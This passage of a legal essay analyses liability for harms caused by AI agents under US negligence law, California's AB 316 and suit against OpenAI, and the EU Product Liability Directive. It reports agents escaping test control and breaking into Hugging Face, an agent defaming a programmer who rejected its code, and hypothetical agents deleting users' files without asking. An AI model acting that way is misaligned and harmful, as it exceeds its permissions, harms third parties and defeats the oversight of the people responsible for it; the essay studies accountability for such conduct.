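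American states still disagree about whether foreseeability belongs in the question of duty. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it. Most states keep it and, according to a study by Cardi that Abungu relies on, most courts look closely at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. In such a state, a judge could end the hospital case on the ground that nobody could have predicted this scheduling error.

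### Whether developers choose unpredictability

Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let developers escape liability in this way, because they made their agents unpredictable. He traces the problem to what he calls "abstraction choices". Engineers abstract when they define a component by its inputs, its outputs and how they are related, and ignore everything else. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, assumes a supply of water and beans and doesn't ask where they come from.

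Abungu argues that AI developers do something similar when they build on large neural networks, which learn rules nobody can read, instead of simpler models such as decision trees. They accept the loss of transparency because the networks perform better. They also choose to give an agent goals instead of programming each decision. In his view, developers should not benefit if those choices later make an accident hard to foresee. He compares this to cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose own conduct had left the injured person without evidence.

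The known causes of variation between runs only partly support this. A developer or model provider chooses whether to sample tokens at random, and whether to accept a slower server to remove the effect of batching. But removing both sources of variation would only make the agent repeatable, so it would demote the heart patient every time it was given the same records.

Other causes come from the people and data the agent works with. Someone other than the developer left the urgency field blank, and the developer can't control what a web search returns or how vaguely an employee words a request. Feedback, which lets early differences spread, is a choice only in the sense that building an agent is a choice.

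The simpler models that Abungu recommends are realistic alternatives for some jobs. A hospital could rank patients with a scoring rule that a doctor can read, so a developer that used an opaque model for this would have to explain why. But nobody knows how to make a decision tree that repairs unfamiliar software or handles requests in ordinary language, so the only agents that can currently do those jobs are unpredictable.

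Abungu expects the objection that complex models are unpredictable by nature. He replies that building such models is itself a form of abstraction, and that more thoughtful choices could make them considerably more predictable, though he offers little evidence of how much more. He is more convincing on a related objection, that every company in the industry builds models this way. Courts have long held that an industry's usual practice can fall short of reasonable care.

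A narrower version of his premise is easier to defend. The developer chose to release an agent that would act on hospital records it had never seen, even though it did not choose the blank field. It also decided whether the agent could lower a critical patient's priority without asking anyone. These decisions determined how much harm an unpredictable step could do, and a court can examine them without settling whether neural networks are inherently opaque. But the hospital may have made some of the same decisions, so the narrower premise doesn't apply only to the developer.

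### Abungu's proposal

Abungu would keep the parts of the law that already help injured people, replace the duty rules that obstruct them, and still have the jury examine the facts in detail.

Abungu would not change the approach of courts in states such as Oregon, which already presume that harm was foreseeable when they consider duty. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but can set it aside for policy reasons. A developer there might argue that the social value of AI in healthcare outweighs the risks of an open-ended duty. Abungu would allow such arguments only in extraordinary circumstances, such as when national security is at stake.

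The largest change he proposes is for states such as New York, where courts decide duty from the facts of each case. He would have them treat as foreseeable the whole category of personal injuries resulting from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. (Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.) The heart patient's family would no longer have to show at the outset that the developer could have predicted this scheduling error.

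The claimants would still have to persuade a jury that the developer had been careless and that its carelessness was closely enough connected to the death. Abungu leaves these two requirements, breach and proximate cause, unchanged because he thinks juries already apply them fairly to both sides. He also rejects the idea that claimants should have to trace an injury to a particular design choice, since the same choices make an agent both risky and useful.

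### The case for a narrower duty

People can take care only against dangers they have some way of knowing about. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the nineteenth-century American jurist, thought an act excusable if the actor "neither did nor could, with due care, have foreseen any harm resulting". A developer told only to prevent injuries from "malfunction" does not know from this what to build. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites, argue that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to produce extra precautions, because nobody knows which ones to take.

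The developer can't keep testing until the errors stop, either. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that each further improvement in accuracy takes far more data and time than the last, and that perfection is unattainable. At some point, the cost of removing another error exceeds the benefit.

Hindsight makes this worse. After the patient's death, it seems obvious that a clinic might type "urgent" in the wrong place, but before release that was one of thousands of ways a record could be incomplete. Courts are supposed to judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time. Abungu's category makes this harder because, once an agent has hurt somebody, almost anything it did will count as misuse, misalignment or malfunction. A judge who applied the category would therefore hardly be considering foreseeability.

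The hospital may also have been better placed than the developer to prevent the death. It knew how its referring clinics filled in their forms, and it decided whether a nurse would check the list. If the developer always pays, the hospital has less reason to check. Herbosch notes that a deployer could in theory prevent harm by verifying every output, but this would cancel most of the benefit of using an agent.

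Finally, a broad duty could keep useful products off the market. One agent may run in thousands of hospitals, and its developer could be sued over every death caused by scheduling. Suppose that in a year the agent caused five deaths and prevented fifty by getting other patients into surgery sooner. The five families could sue, but the fifty survivors would not know that the agent had saved them. Herbosch calls this the externalisation of benefits and sees it as a complication for strict liability. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may withdraw a product that saves lives overall.

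### Replies to the case for a narrower duty

A developer that understands a kind of harm can take precautions against it, even if it knows nothing about the path that leads to it. For example, requiring a nurse's approval protects a patient from errors that nobody has imagined, provided that they all lead to the same dangerous result. Many useful precautions work this way, so the argument that nobody can guard against an unknown risk is wrong to assume that a precaution has to match the particular error.

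Abungu gives a weaker answer to Esper and Keating. He accepts that their point about precaution has some merit, but says that a wider duty serves other purposes, such as giving injured people better access to legal protection. But if compensation were the main aim, negligence would be a poor way to achieve it, because a careful developer pays nothing no matter how badly someone is hurt.

Hindsight is a real problem, and Abungu's proposal moves it from the judge to the jury, which will have heard from the dead patient's family. Abungu trusts juries because they have dealt with complicated science before. Documents from before the accident protect better against hindsight, because test results, staff warnings and published system cards show what a developer knew at the time. OpenAI's record of the June alert does this for the July break-in at Hugging Face. A careful developer can also use such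 documents to show that it looked for trouble and found none.

If the hospital was also careless, the court can hold both it and the developer responsible. The patient could have done nothing to prevent the harm, and may not have known that an agent was involved. Herbosch thinks it is pointless to leave losses with such people in the hope that they will be more careful. The hospital's carelessness is therefore a good reason to make it pay a share of the damages, but not to release the developer at the start. However, Yao argues that describing failures in general terms helps to establish that somebody owed a duty of care but doesn't settle how to divide the fault among several parties.

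Abungu responds to the concern about unlimited liability by saying that his proposal covers only personal injury and that a developer can still win on breach or proximate cause. This addresses the fear of unlimited damages better than the cost of being sued, because a developer that would eventually win before a jury still has to pay its lawyers until then, or settle. A large AI company can absorb these costs more easily than a small firm that sells scheduling software to clinics. Abungu also describes personal injury cases as a small subset of AI applications, but this may become less true as hospitals and carmakers use more agents.

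Despite these costs, a fairly wide duty seems better than letting a judge dismiss the case because the path to the harm was strange, since dismissal would protect careless developers as well as careful ones. The category could be narrower than the one Abungu proposes. A court could ask what injuries someone would expect if an agent did this particular job badly, without deciding whether every malfunction was foreseeable. Delayed surgery would clearly qualify in the hospital case.

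### Refining negligence or adopting strict liability

Herbosch thinks AI agents require adjustments to existing law, not a new system. He thinks many scholars exaggerate how unpredictable AI is, because the type of output an existing system will produce is generally foreseeable, even though the exact output is not. He also thinks the supposedly new problems resemble familiar ones. For example, it can be hard to prove that a better agent would have prevented an injury, but courts already face this difficulty in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure that better treatment would have saved the patient.

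Herbosch's point about types of output works well for the hospital agent, which produces a ranked list, but less well for an agent with a command line and internet access, whose output could be almost any action a person can take on a computer. He was writing in 2025 about systems that perform specific tasks, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later don't quite fit that description.

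He also identifies a weakness in negligence law that better foresight would not fix. A defendant that takes proper care owes no damages for the harm that remains, so it has little reason to do the risky activity less often. In the earlier invented example, a clean-up agent deleted something the user wanted in one run out of 10,000. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would owe nothing for these deletions, whether its customers started 50,000 runs a day or five million.

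Strict liability would make the developer pay for all of these harms. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, an American law professor, argues for treating the most advanced AI somewhat like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Someone whose tiger bites off a neighbour's hand has to pay even after taking reasonable precautions, because the law considers keeping a tiger abnormally dangerous. Weil believes that negligence gives AI companies too little reason to reduce their risks because an injured person must prove carelessness.

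He would add other measures. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses compulsory insurance for companies that train and deploy advanced systems. A Harvard College (2026) announcement of one of his talks describes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's actual loss) for risks too large to insure. He acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that these recommendations are much more controversial than his description of current law.

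If courts keep using negligence, Weil wants them to describe harm broadly. According to Abungu, Weil thinks a developer should be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. Weil applies this to proximate cause, but Abungu concentrates on duty because a court that finds no duty dismisses the claim before considering proximate cause.

Herbosch also considers strict liability probably the best choice for highly complex applications such as autonomous vehicles, with liability reduced when the deployer was careless. The two positions therefore differ mainly on how many agents strict liability should cover. The developer of a scheduling agent could reasonably object that its product is too unlike dynamite to warrant it.

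### Dogs, tigers and their owners

The law on dog bites offers a middle course between requiring proof of carelessness and treating every AI agent like a tiger, whose owner is assumed to know of the danger. Under the traditional common-law rule, owners who know that their dog is unusually dangerous are liable for its bites without proof of carelessness, even if they could not have predicted when it would bite or whom. Statutes in many American states now make dog owners liable even for a first bite.

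Under the dog rule, a developer's liability would depend on what it knew about the agent's tendencies. If tests had shown that the scheduling agent sometimes ignored comments marked "urgent", the developer would pay for the resulting injuries even though it could not have predicted which patients would be hurt. A tiger rule would suit agents whose purpose makes them obviously dangerous, such as those built to break into computers.

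A group at Harvard uses the comparison with dogs for a different purpose. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), the law lecturer Jordi Weinstock sorts agents by how dangerous they are and by whether anyone controls and answers for them. A Pomeranian is fairly harmless and has an owner whom a victim can sue. A pit bull is dangerous but also has an owner. Foxes and wolves have no owner, and wolves are the dangerous ones. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* gives the example of a pit bull as an AI system that helps prioritise emergency patients. Hospitals and manufacturers can be liable for such a system.

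Some of the agents that the group compares to ownerless animals did have owners. Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents belonged to OpenAI and ran in its own tests. Weinstock's example of a fox is an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code. This appears to be the incident that Yao discusses, in which a person had reportedly set the agent up, given it wide freedom to publish, and not reviewed the post. In both cases someone had lost control of an agent or never exercised control over it, which is a reason to hold that person responsible. For agents that are harder to trace, Weinstock suggests a digital collar that identifies the owner and lists the agent's permissions.

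The comparison with dogs also fits developers less clearly than deployers. The hospital resembles the dog's owner, and the developer resembles the breeder, who isn't normally liable when a customer's dog bites. But one dog's bite is little evidence about other dogs, whereas an agent's error in one hospital is evidence about every copy that runs on the same model. The developer is the party most likely to hear about errors from many hospitals, and it can correct all the copies at once. A dog rule for agents should therefore treat a serious incident anywhere as notice to the developer, once the developer has learned of it or would have done so by tracking incidents properly.

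### Whether strict liability escapes foreseeability

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but foreseeability still matters when a court decides which activities are covered. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, calls an activity abnormally dangerous only if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. A court would have to find that agents of a certain type pose such a risk, but not that anyone could have foreseen the step that hurt the claimant.

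For this kind of strict liability, the activity must also be uncommon. That requirement would become a serious obstacle for anyone suing over an ordinary office or hospital agent as more businesses use such agents. Legislators could avoid the problem by naming the agents to which strict liability applies, but they too would first have to recognise the danger.

Even under strict liability, foreseeability can matter when a court decides which injuries the rule covers. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because this was not the kind of harm that makes blasting dangerous. Similarly, if a court imposed strict liability for hacking agents because they might break into computers, it might not apply the rule when one of them defamed somebody.

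Under strict liability, therefore, foreseeing the kind of harm still matters, but foreseeing the step that led to it does not. A developer that knows how often a harm will occur can plan for it. If it knows that about five deletions a day will cost its customers $2,000 each, it can set aside $10,000 a day, buy insurance, or change the agent if that is cheaper. It can't budget this way for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

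Under strict liability, a developer must pay for injuries whether or not it was careless. It may therefore have a better reason to look for unforeseen paths to harm than it would under negligence, because discovering a danger early saves it money. Under negligence, an investigation can produce documents that prove the developer knew of the danger. The advantage of strict liability weakens if the law excuses developers for risks that nobody could have discovered at the time, as some product liability rules do.

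### What care could consist of

Even without strict liability, a court can judge a developer's precautions without asking it to predict an agent's steps. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it and *L* is the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the probability, *P* becomes the size of the reduction.

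Suppose that requiring a nurse's approval for certain changes costs a hospital $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a fatal scheduling error from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If the court values a death at $10 million, the approval step prevents an expected loss of 0.008 × $10 million, or $80,000 a year. Leaving it out would be careless, even though nobody knows which patient the agent would have demoted. Keating thinks the law should demand more protection from physical injury than this calculation does. The calculation also needs an estimate of the error rate, which is hard to obtain for rare accidents.

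Yao proposes a list of precautions called the "Reasonable Agent" standard. Before an agent does anything irreversible, financially significant, legally consequential or likely to affect outsiders, it should describe the action and wait for someone to confirm it. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask before many technically risky operations. Yao wants them to ask before legally important ones too, such as publishing factual claims about a person. A user who knowingly turns confirmations off may bear more of the blame, but a general permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover sending defamatory ones.

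The agent should also show how sure it is and where its information came from. A note beside the heart patient's name that the urgency field was blank might have prompted a phone call.

During long tasks, the agent should check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Developers can support this with limits on the number of tool calls, permissions that expire, or a separate program that reviews the agent's work. Such checks are useful when an agent has drifted into a different task, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The checks would have done little on the accounting firm's server, because deleting "old_exports" did free up disk space, as the user wanted. Only a confirmation step could have stopped that agent, because it was pursuing the right goal by a harmful method.

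Finally, the developer or deployer should log instructions, tool calls, approvals and permissions in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A court could use the logs to answer Yao's four questions: whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the agent's permissions covered the act, and whether the act crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. The answer to all four is yes for the deletion of "old_exports", so the court would examine the missing confirmation and whoever had decided to do without it. If the company in charge of the logs had lost them or recorded too little, Yao would let the court hold that against the company.

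Yao points out that courts can verify these features more easily than the reasoning inside a neural network. But their presence doesn't prove that they work. He admits that nobody has tested the standard against court decisions and that users may come to approve everything out of habit. Suppose the hospital agent makes 400 changes a day and asks a nurse to confirm each one. By the afternoon, the nurse will probably be clicking without reading. If the agent asks only about the six changes that move a critical patient down the list, the nurse has time to think about them.

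A developer can test a confirmation step by slipping deliberately wrong changes into a trial run and counting how many the nurses reject. If the nurses approve most of them, the developer knows before release that its main safeguard is weak. It would then have difficulty persuading a jury that having the agent ask for permission was enough to count as reasonable care.

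## California's bar on the defence that the AI acted on its own

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) has barred developers in civil cases from using the defence that the AI acted on its own. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, so the dispute over how broadly to describe the harm continues.

### What AB 316 removes and what it keeps

Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* gives the full text of the statute, which covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. This includes developers, deployers, users and companies that adapt someone else's model. The original wording, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), mentioned only those who developed or used the AI. The statute's definition of AI is broad enough to include spam filters as well as agents.

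None of these defendants may argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still raise any other defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and show that someone else was at fault. The original bill contained no such assurance. According to a California Legislature analysis, Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified how the bill would affect other defences and evidence. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes a week later by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

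In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), Krell, the bill's author, referred to AI that had "coaxed children into self-harm". But the bill's wording applies to any harm, including a deleted folder. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right, because AB 316 doesn't by itself make anybody liable, and a claimant still has to prove negligence or some other legal wrong.

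The law oddly lists causation and foreseeability among the affirmative defences. A defendant normally has to prove an affirmative defence, whereas in a negligence case the claimant has to prove causation and foreseeability. Claimants could therefore argue that developers now carry the burden of proof on both. This argument is probably weak, since the clause only preserves what a defendant may present and doesn't mention the burden of proof.

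The line between the forbidden defence and a permitted argument about foreseeability is harder to draw. A developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm because nobody can predict an agent's steps, which is very close to arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. But if a court refused all evidence of what the developer could have expected from the agent, the clause that protects evidence on foreseeability would have no effect.

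One way to draw the line is to ask whether the argument would still work if an ordinary script had done the same damage. "Nobody could have known it would pick that folder" would fail for a script, because a reviewer could have read the rule it used to pick the folder. "Nobody had reason to think that a clean-up tool could cause this sort of loss" might succeed for a script or an agent. This test does not work for harms that only an agent could cause, such as persuading a stranger to hand over a password. For those, a court would have to ask directly whether a careful developer would have expected that kind of harm.

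### The disk-space agent in a California court

If the accounting firm's clients sue both the firm and the agent's developer in California, neither can argue in its defence that the agent decided by itself to delete "old_exports". The bar applies to the firm as well as the developer because the firm used the agent.

The developer can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected this kind of harm. If the court describes the harm as the loss of data the user wanted to keep, the argument will probably fail, given OpenAI's February warning and the many public reports of such losses. A more detailed description, which mentions the tax receipts and the folder's name and age, would help the developer. AB 316 does not specify which description to use.

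The developer would have a stronger case if the agent instead freed the space by moving the folder to a public file-sharing site, where a thief found the clients' tax records and took out loans in their names. The firm would have lost no data, so a developer that had prepared for wrongful deletions could say it had not expected identity theft from a clean-up tool. The clients would reply that any agent with private files and an internet connection might publish them. Their reply seems more convincing, because leaks are a familiar danger wherever software handles private records, but AB 316 does not stop the developer from contesting it.

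The developer can also dispute causation, for instance by showing that the drive was about to fail and the folder would have been lost anyway. It can point out that the firm kept only one copy of the receipts and let the agent delete files without asking. The firm can answer that the developer sold an agent that deletes folders it has never opened. A jury can divide the fault between the developer and the firm.

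California's legislators have therefore rejected, at least as a defence in civil cases, Matthias's conclusion that nobody is responsible when a machine acts unpredictably. But the clients may still recover nothing if both companies took reasonable care.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, this was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. The state is suing the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others it has not yet named.

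The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second, public nuisance law, covers conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

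The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI was well aware that its models "do not behave predictably". These allegations are compatible because OpenAI could foresee trouble without being able to predict its agents' steps. In the state's view, this unpredictability, which developers usually offer as an excuse, was itself a reason to expect trouble when OpenAI removed the agents' safeguards and failed to watch them.

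To show prior knowledge, the state alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Such general warnings are weak evidence about a particular test in July 2026. The state has a much stronger allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks. OpenAI's account of the alerts in May and June partly supports this. OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state treats this as evidence of poor monitoring, so OpenAI's ignorance may hurt its case.

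#### The 80 incidents

The figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from what OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office. In a statement, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest that there were 80 such attacks. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI maintains it has found no other incident as severe.

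The figure also doesn't give a rate, because the number of tests is missing. Eighty losses of control in a thousand runs would be alarming. If there were ten million runs, losses of control would be rare, but OpenAI would still have seen enough of them to plan for them.

An incident could have warned OpenAI about the July attack only if OpenAI knew or should have known of it beforehand. The state cites a June intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal, but it also says that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face. Incidents that came to light later are weak evidence of what OpenAI foresaw in July. They are more relevant to whether a judge should order changes now, which depends on what OpenAI's agents are likely to do next.

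#### What the state wants

The state is asking the court to order changes to how OpenAI works. It also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. NPR describes the financial claim as one for damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties and equitable relief, so compensating victims isn't the suit's main purpose.

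The penalties could be small. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total would be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI allegedly misled. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, thinks the case could also be useful because a judge could order better monitoring and the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. That evidence might show what OpenAI's staff expected before they restarted the tests in July, though the public may never see it if the parties settle.

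The claim about misleading statements depends least on foresight. If OpenAI told the public that it constantly supervised its tests but did not, the statement was misleading whether or not an agent ever escaped. A developer can avoid this type of claim by describing its precautions accurately.

#### OpenAI's reply and the role of AB 316

According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singled the company out. He also pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by supplying little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI denies this and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times.

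These are statements to the press, and OpenAI may argue something different in court. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has publicly described the attack as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". If OpenAI used that description as a defence, the state could invoke AB 316. OpenAI might respond that AB 316 applies only when AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and that the plaintiff here is the people of California, most of whom were at worst put at risk.

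Even if OpenAI won that point, it would gain little, because the state's case is about decisions that people made, such as removing safeguards and continuing to test after warnings. Bonta made the same point at his press conference: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

The filing is the latest procedural step in Bonta's suit, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta discussed the suit again in his newsletter on 22 November, as reported in Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

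### Intent under federal computer-crime law

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. Its central offences require someone to have accessed a computer intentionally and without permission. One of them covers damage that an intruder causes recklessly, but the entry must still be intentional. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. A prosecutor would have to find a person who did, or persuade a court to treat the agents' choices as the company's intentions.

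This is a stricter requirement than foreseeing the step. An engineer might predict that an agent will break into a particular company without wanting it to. Carelessness alone, even if serious, does not meet the requirement.

A federal appeals court's ruling of 5 August 2026 in Amazon's case against Perplexity gives little guidance on agents that attack a stranger unasked. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. The customer deliberately sends the agent there, and the dispute is about whether a customer can authorise an agent that Amazon does not want on its site. At Hugging Face, no customer had sent the agents or lent them an account, and the missing element was intent.

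### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would fill part of this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it sets different conditions for developers and for operators, the people or companies that run an agent.

A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place despite knowing, or having reason to know, that its agent could hack. It would not need to have intended or predicted an attack. Almost any developer of a leading model has reason to know that the model can hack, and OpenAI was measuring that ability in July. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is close to the question a jury considers in a negligence case.

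That is a low threshold for a crime, since criminal law usually requires more than failing to realise something one had reason to know. Murphy said that the heads of large AI companies could go to prison. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports a narrower proposal that Hawley had described before the announcement, which would let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents are capable of criminal conduct.

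An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss through hacking. Read literally, this means liability depends on whether the agent was reckless. A person is reckless if they consciously ignore a serious risk, and it is unclear how anyone would prove that about an agent. Hawley's earlier description, of users who deploy agents recklessly, was more workable because a court knows how to examine a person's decision to give an agent passwords and leave it unattended.

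The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop hacking offences by developers and operators. Congress had not passed it by 9 November, when the law firm Dickinson Wright discussed it in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Even if it passes, prosecutors could not use its criminal provisions against OpenAI for the July attack, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. It also would not help the accounting firm's clients, because the agent that deleted their receipts had permission to be on the server and did not hack anything.

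### Contracts that pass responsibility to customers

Legislators are trying to make developers answer for their agents, but at least one large provider has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright.

Such a term may prevent the accounting firm from recovering its own losses from the developer, such as the cost of trying to restore the folder. If the contract also contains an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse the other side, the firm may have to repay the developer for what the developer pays the clients.

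The term doesn't bind the clients, because a contract can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to it. Their claim against the developer rests on California's Civil Code rather than the contract. The Code makes people responsible for injuries that their lack of ordinary care causes "to another", whether or not the two have ever dealt with each other. The developer can still tell the jury that the firm was careless, as AB 316 expressly allows, but it has to point to the firm's conduct, such as keeping no backup, rather than its agreement to the term.

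An indemnity also protects the developer only up to the amount the customer can pay. Suppose the firm has promised to reimburse the developer in full but has only $50,000. If the clients win $200,000 from the developer, the developer bears the remaining $150,000. If the clients could sue only the firm, they would bear that shortfall.

However, the clients' contract with the accounting firm may limit what they can claim from the firm. If so, the developer could be the only company they can recover their full loss from, and its terms with the firm would not protect it against the clients' claims.

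## Liability for unexpected behaviour in the European Union

In California, people harmed by an agent still have to prove that somebody was careless or broke some other legal rule. Some people harmed in the European Union will soon have an alternative. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires the manufacturer of a defective product to pay for certain kinds of damage even if it was careful, and counts software as a product. The EU's 27 member states must write the directive into their national law, and it applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

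The directive's preamble would hold a manufacturer liable for a product that develops unexpected behaviour. But one of the directive's articles exempts a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect, and developers of agents will probably rely on this exemption.

### Family videos deleted during an installation

Suppose a woman in Munich subscribes to a newly released AI agent in March 2027 and asks it to install a game for her son. The disk is too full, so the agent deletes a folder called "phone_backup_2019" and reports that the game is ready. The folder held the only copies of the family's videos from the boy's first years. A data recovery firm recovers about half of them for €900.

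An agent is a product even if it runs on the developer's servers. The European Union explains this in recital 13 of its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Courts use recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law, to interpret its articles, but only the articles are binding. If one company built the agent on another's model, a person harmed by the agent can sue both, provided a defect in the model made the agent defective. The model's maker is not liable if it proves that the problem lay in the agent's design, for instance because the software around the model let it delete files without asking. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the harmed person can also claim against its importer or authorised representative.

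A contract cannot limit this liability, so a term making customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes would not defeat her claim. The claim might fail if she had been careless herself, for example by approving the deletion after a warning that named the folder.

She can claim the €900 because the directive covers the destruction of private data. The videos that the firm could not recover are harder to value because they have no market price. Compensation for distress depends on national law, so she could win her case and still receive very little.

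Only natural persons can claim, and only for some kinds of loss:

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The death of the heart patient whom the hospital's agent moved down the list | Yes |
| Family videos deleted from a home computer | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
| Videos that the owner also uses for work | No |
| Clients' tax receipts deleted from the accounting firm's server | Probably not, because the firm used them in its work |
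| Identity theft after an agent publishes private files | Probably not, because the directive leaves out privacy breaches and purely financial losses |

Any professional use of the data rules out a claim, so the accounting firm's clients would probably have to rely on national negligence law or their contracts. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a summary by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, describes this exclusion as covering only data used exclusively for professional purposes, but that is the rule for physical property.

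### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A court has to consider what the public at large can expect, given the product's design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. The woman therefore has to show that people who ask an agent to install a game are entitled to expect it not to delete their personal files, but she doesn't have to show that the developer could have predicted the deletion.

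The developer might reply that its agent makes such a mistake only once in 10,000 installations, and that people who manage their own disks do worse. The directive does not specify an acceptable failure rate, and no useful product is perfectly safe. But most people would expect software to ask before permanently deleting a folder they never mentioned, so the woman seems to have the better argument.

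A low failure rate doesn't necessarily protect a manufacturer. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court could treat a device as defective because it belonged to a series with an abnormal potential for harm, without proof that that particular device was faulty. Recital 30 keeps a version of this rule. Copies of an agent that run on the same model and harness resemble a production series, so one customer's successful claim could help others.

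According to recital 31, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. OpenAI's February warning about clean-up commands would not make a defective agent safe. The warning would also make it harder for a developer to argue that nobody could have discovered the danger.

### Learning and unexpected behaviour

Courts must also consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release affects a product. The European Union reasons in recital 32 that people can legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product able "to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

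This resembles Abungu's argument that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they built into their agents, but a recital can't create liability by itself, and the woman would still have to establish a defect. The sentence also follows one about products that learn after release, whereas the model inside an agent usually stays the same after training. A developer could argue that its agent had not "developed" anything, because the same model would have produced the same deletion on the day of release, given the same input and random numbers.

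The woman can convincingly answer that courts must consider the design of every product, whether or not it learns. An agent that can delete personal files without asking was designed that way from the start. Recital 32 still helps her against a developer who argues that nobody can expect a product known to be unpredictable to behave safely.

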